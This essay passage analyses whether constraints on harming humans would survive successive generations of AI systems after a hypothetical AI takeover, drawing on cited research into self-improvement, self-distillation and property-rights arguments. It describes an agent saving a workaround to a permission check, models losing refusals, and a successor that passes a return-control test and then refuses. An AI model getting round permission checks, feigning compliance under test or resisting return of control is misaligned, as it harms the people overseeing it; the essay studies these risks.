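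An AI that accepted a long mandate would probably not still be in power when the mandate ended. If a new model took over every six months, a fifty-year mandate would have to last through about a hundred successions, and a successor might not regard its predecessor's promise as its own.

The selection problem also does not apply to AI systems that played no part in the takeover. One of them might later displace the first controlling AI and still have the constraints its human developers gave it. But those constraints would put it at a disadvantage in the struggle unless its rival had similar ones.

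### How a constraint could reach a successor

Omohundro's argument that an AI will protect its goals does not extend easily to side constraints. An AI that wants paperclips will try to build successors that want paperclips. But a ban on killing sometimes prevents it from making more paperclips, so a successor without the ban would serve its goals better. If the ban covers only the AI's own acts, building such a successor does not break it. Similarly, someone who never lies might hire a salesman who does. A post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website mentions that AI systems might remove a constraint while improving themselves, or leave it out of their successors.

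A ban on killing might also cover deaths that the AI could foresee, just as people blame someone who gives a gun to a known murderer. The AI then could not build a successor that it knew would kill people. Usually, though, it would know only that the successor might kill people. A ban on taking any risk with human lives would forbid almost everything, including driving a lorry. If the ban allowed small risks, the AI could take one at each succession, and those risks would add up over many successions.

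Constraints could still pass from one AI to the next without anyone intending it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI systems can pass on safe or unsafe behaviour, including through weights, training data, stored memories, reusable skills and the procedures that produce later updates. In one example, a coding agent finds a way round a permission check and saves it as a skill. The workaround earns a high score, so the agent reuses it, and a model trained on records of the agent's work learns to do the same.

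Respect for permissions could spread in the same way, but only if the process that selects updates penalises violations. Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks violations will keep favouring the shortcut. They recommend building safety checks into the selection process. After a takeover, AI rulers would decide what to check for, and they might have no reason to include harm to humans.

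An AI could pass on a constraint more reliably if the constraint included a rule about successors, such as "harm no humans, and build nothing that lacks this rule". Each generation would have to inherit both parts, because one that inherited only the ban on harm could leave it out of the next. An AI that could not tell whether its successors had the rule would have to stop building them.

An AI that could reliably pass on a constraint could perhaps pass on its goals too. People might then be safe indefinitely under rulers whose aims never changed. Drift could restore human control only if the constraint lasted while the goals changed. This is possible because a short rule is easier to state and test than a complicated set of goals. A line of AI systems might keep a ban on killing while its other values drifted, much as many human societies have changed their religion, government and economy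 while still forbidding murder.

### A norm protecting predecessors

AI systems might also have a selfish reason to protect people. Each generation would eventually be weaker than its successors, so it would benefit from a norm of leaving predecessors alone. It could support this norm by leaving its own predecessors alone, including humans, the first of them. Nobody would have to copy the constraint from one AI to the next, because every generation would have the same reason to observe it.

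Robin Hanson has long argued that people should worry less about the values of future machines and more about the law that humans and machines share. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asks readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. Most people would look for a place where they could do well without fearing for their lives or property, and few would choose by comparing survey answers about values. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have little to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect what they own. Hanson thinks humans could do well for a long time if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans.

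In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who think and act very differently. These people need to understand one another's language and know what behaviour to expect, but they do not need to want the same things. If he is right, value drift would matter little to people as long as the law survived it.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace explains why the law might survive. She describes law as a commitment by the members of a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority, and each person approached has a reason to report the plot. Even if the plot succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group that has learned to rob minorities, and some of them may be next. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both could deter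 AI systems too.

Guive Assadi makes a similar case in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take everything Alaskans own, when they could easily change the constitution or win a civil war. He thinks this is partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he agrees with a picture of the future in which AI systems do essentially all the work and people live off the land and companies they own. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to have the right to make contracts and hold property. They argue that without these rights, humans and AI systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other.

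A simple inequality shows what the selfish argument requires. Let *g* be what an AI would gain by taking everything humans own, *L* what it would lose if its successors did the same to it, and *δ* the amount by which robbing humans would raise the chance of that happening. Restraint pays if

*δL* > *g*.

If humans own 1% as much as the AI expects to own when it becomes obsolete, the AI does better by not robbing them as long as doing so would raise its own risk of later being robbed by more than one percentage point. People might therefore be safer if they were relatively poor. The disagreement is mostly about the size of this increase in risk, *δ*, because robbing humans would endanger an AI only if its successors saw humans and obsolete AI systems as the same sort of victim.

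Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that property rules among AI systems would not protect humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. AI systems could respect one another's property and still take humans' property. They might not need to judge one another by past behaviour, because they could inspect one another's minds or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and they predict that humans would end up running it.

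Assadi replies that people cannot bargain with most animals, whereas AI systems can talk to us. He notes that an ice cream seller on a beach is safe from Amazon, although Amazon is far better at organising people and drafting contracts. He also doubts that AI systems could coordinate perfectly, since neural networks are hard to interpret and a jointly built AI might contain a hidden back door. But he accepts that his argument fails if AI systems can easily switch to a rule that protects only AI property.

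This rule would be easiest to adopt if an obvious line separated the systems that the law protected from everyone else. Grace warns that such a line would weaken both obstacles she describes. Conspirators could expect one another's support without recruiting anyone, and robbing humans would look like a special case that did not threaten any AI. She therefore recommends a wide range of robots and mixtures of humans and machines, all under the same law. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also advises making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent.

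A violent takeover would make the distinction between humans and AI systems about as prominent as possible. Assadi himself guesses that AI systems would be more likely to take human property if a powerful and clearly separate AI society suddenly confronted ours. The takeover would also break the norm from the start, because the first controlling AI would have done to its predecessors what it hoped its successors would not do to it. That AI could try to restart the norm, much as conquerors often outlaw further conquest, but it would not have to extend the norm to humans. It is therefore much more reasonable to hope for protection through shared law if people lost control gradually and kept their legal rights.

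The norm might also lose support as AI systems improved. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), an abstract for a lecture at the University of Oxford, explains the value of law partly by human limitations. General rules help because people have trouble processing information and coordinating in large numbers, and are prone to favouritism. Agents without these limitations would have less reason to value such rules. If so, the successors most able to rob humans would also have the least need for the law against it. A single AI that ruled the world and could align its successors would not need a norm to protect it from them.

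Even if the norm against robbing predecessors lasted, it would protect only what people still had, and would not require anyone to return what an earlier generation had taken. Hanson expects our "retirement income" to buy a comfortable but not central place in the robots' world. This arrangement resembles the reserve Bales imagines, and it would leave the wider future to AI.

### How long a constraint would last

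The risk of losing a constraint compounds over successions, as it does for goals. If each succession carries an independent 5% risk of losing the constraint, the constraint has about a 36% chance of lasting through twenty successions. With a 1% risk, it has about the same chance of lasting through a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

A temporary ban on killing would improve the chance of restoration only slightly. In the earlier illustration, humans regained control about 5% of the time, or about 9% if there was no risk of extinction. If the ban removes that risk while it lasts, the chance of restoration rises to about 5.5% when each generation has a 5% chance of losing the ban, and to about 7% when each has a 1% chance. The rulers' goals would still usually lock in before humans regained control. These figures greatly understate the ban's value to the people it would keep alive.

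Nobody has measured how often a constraint disappears when one AI builds another, but some experiments show how it could happen. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied recursive self-distillation. In each round, a model that sees a short cue acts as the teacher, and the same model without the cue learns to match its predictions. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

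Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained models in this way on twenty harmful requests that the models had at first refused or answered safely. The cues were harmless, such as the word "Excellent". They then tested the models on a benchmark of 440 other harmful requests. Compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. When the cue was instead an instruction not to help, compliance stayed about the same or fell. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not make the models less safe, but training on some specially selected ones did.

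The models did about as well as before on control tasks such as mathematics, so an AI that tested only its successor's abilities would not have noticed the change. The problem was worse in larger Qwen3 models. In a more realistic version, a simulated user gave friendly feedback and accepted the model's refusals, but compliance in Qwen3 14B still rose to as much as 64%.

These results suggest that a constraint passed from one AI to the next through copied weights can be lost without anyone trying to remove it, even when training begins with safe answers. But they are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the round with the highest scores on a separate set of test questions. Longer training eventually made the models produce nonsense. The experiments covered only two model families, with at most 32 billion parameters, and each round was a small update to a single model, so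 the results do not give a rate of loss per generation. The models' predictions changed most in the first few words of an answer, which suggests that the original safety training was fairly shallow. A more deeply built-in constraint might last longer.

Refusing harmful requests also differs from the constraints that would matter after a takeover. A model that helps anyone who asks has, if anything, become more obedient, so a lineage might lose its ban on harm and still be willing to hand over power on request. The experiment did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that all constraints would disappear together.

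Regular checks might preserve a constraint for longer. In *SAHOO* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, try to improve its work on 189 tasks over up to twenty cycles each. Their system measured how far the model drifted from its starting point, checked whether it still obeyed certain rules, and stopped the process if it drifted too far. Quality rose by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, with no recorded violations in either. On tasks that tested truthfulness, quality rose by only 4% and the model committed 170 violations, 91 of which involved making things up.

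The result is encouraging for rules that are easy to check, such as requiring valid code. It is much weaker evidence about protecting humans, because none of the rules concerned harm to them. The figures also call for some caution, because Sahoo and colleagues give the share of tasks on which the model's work stabilized as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

If the pattern holds for AI successors, a ban on killing would be easier to preserve than a ban on manipulation, because it is usually clear whether someone has died. A requirement to return control when asked would be especially hard to check. An AI could test its successor by asking it to return control, but a successor that recognised the test might agree and then refuse when people really asked. If people did not ask for many AI generations, the requirement could disappear long before anyone found out.
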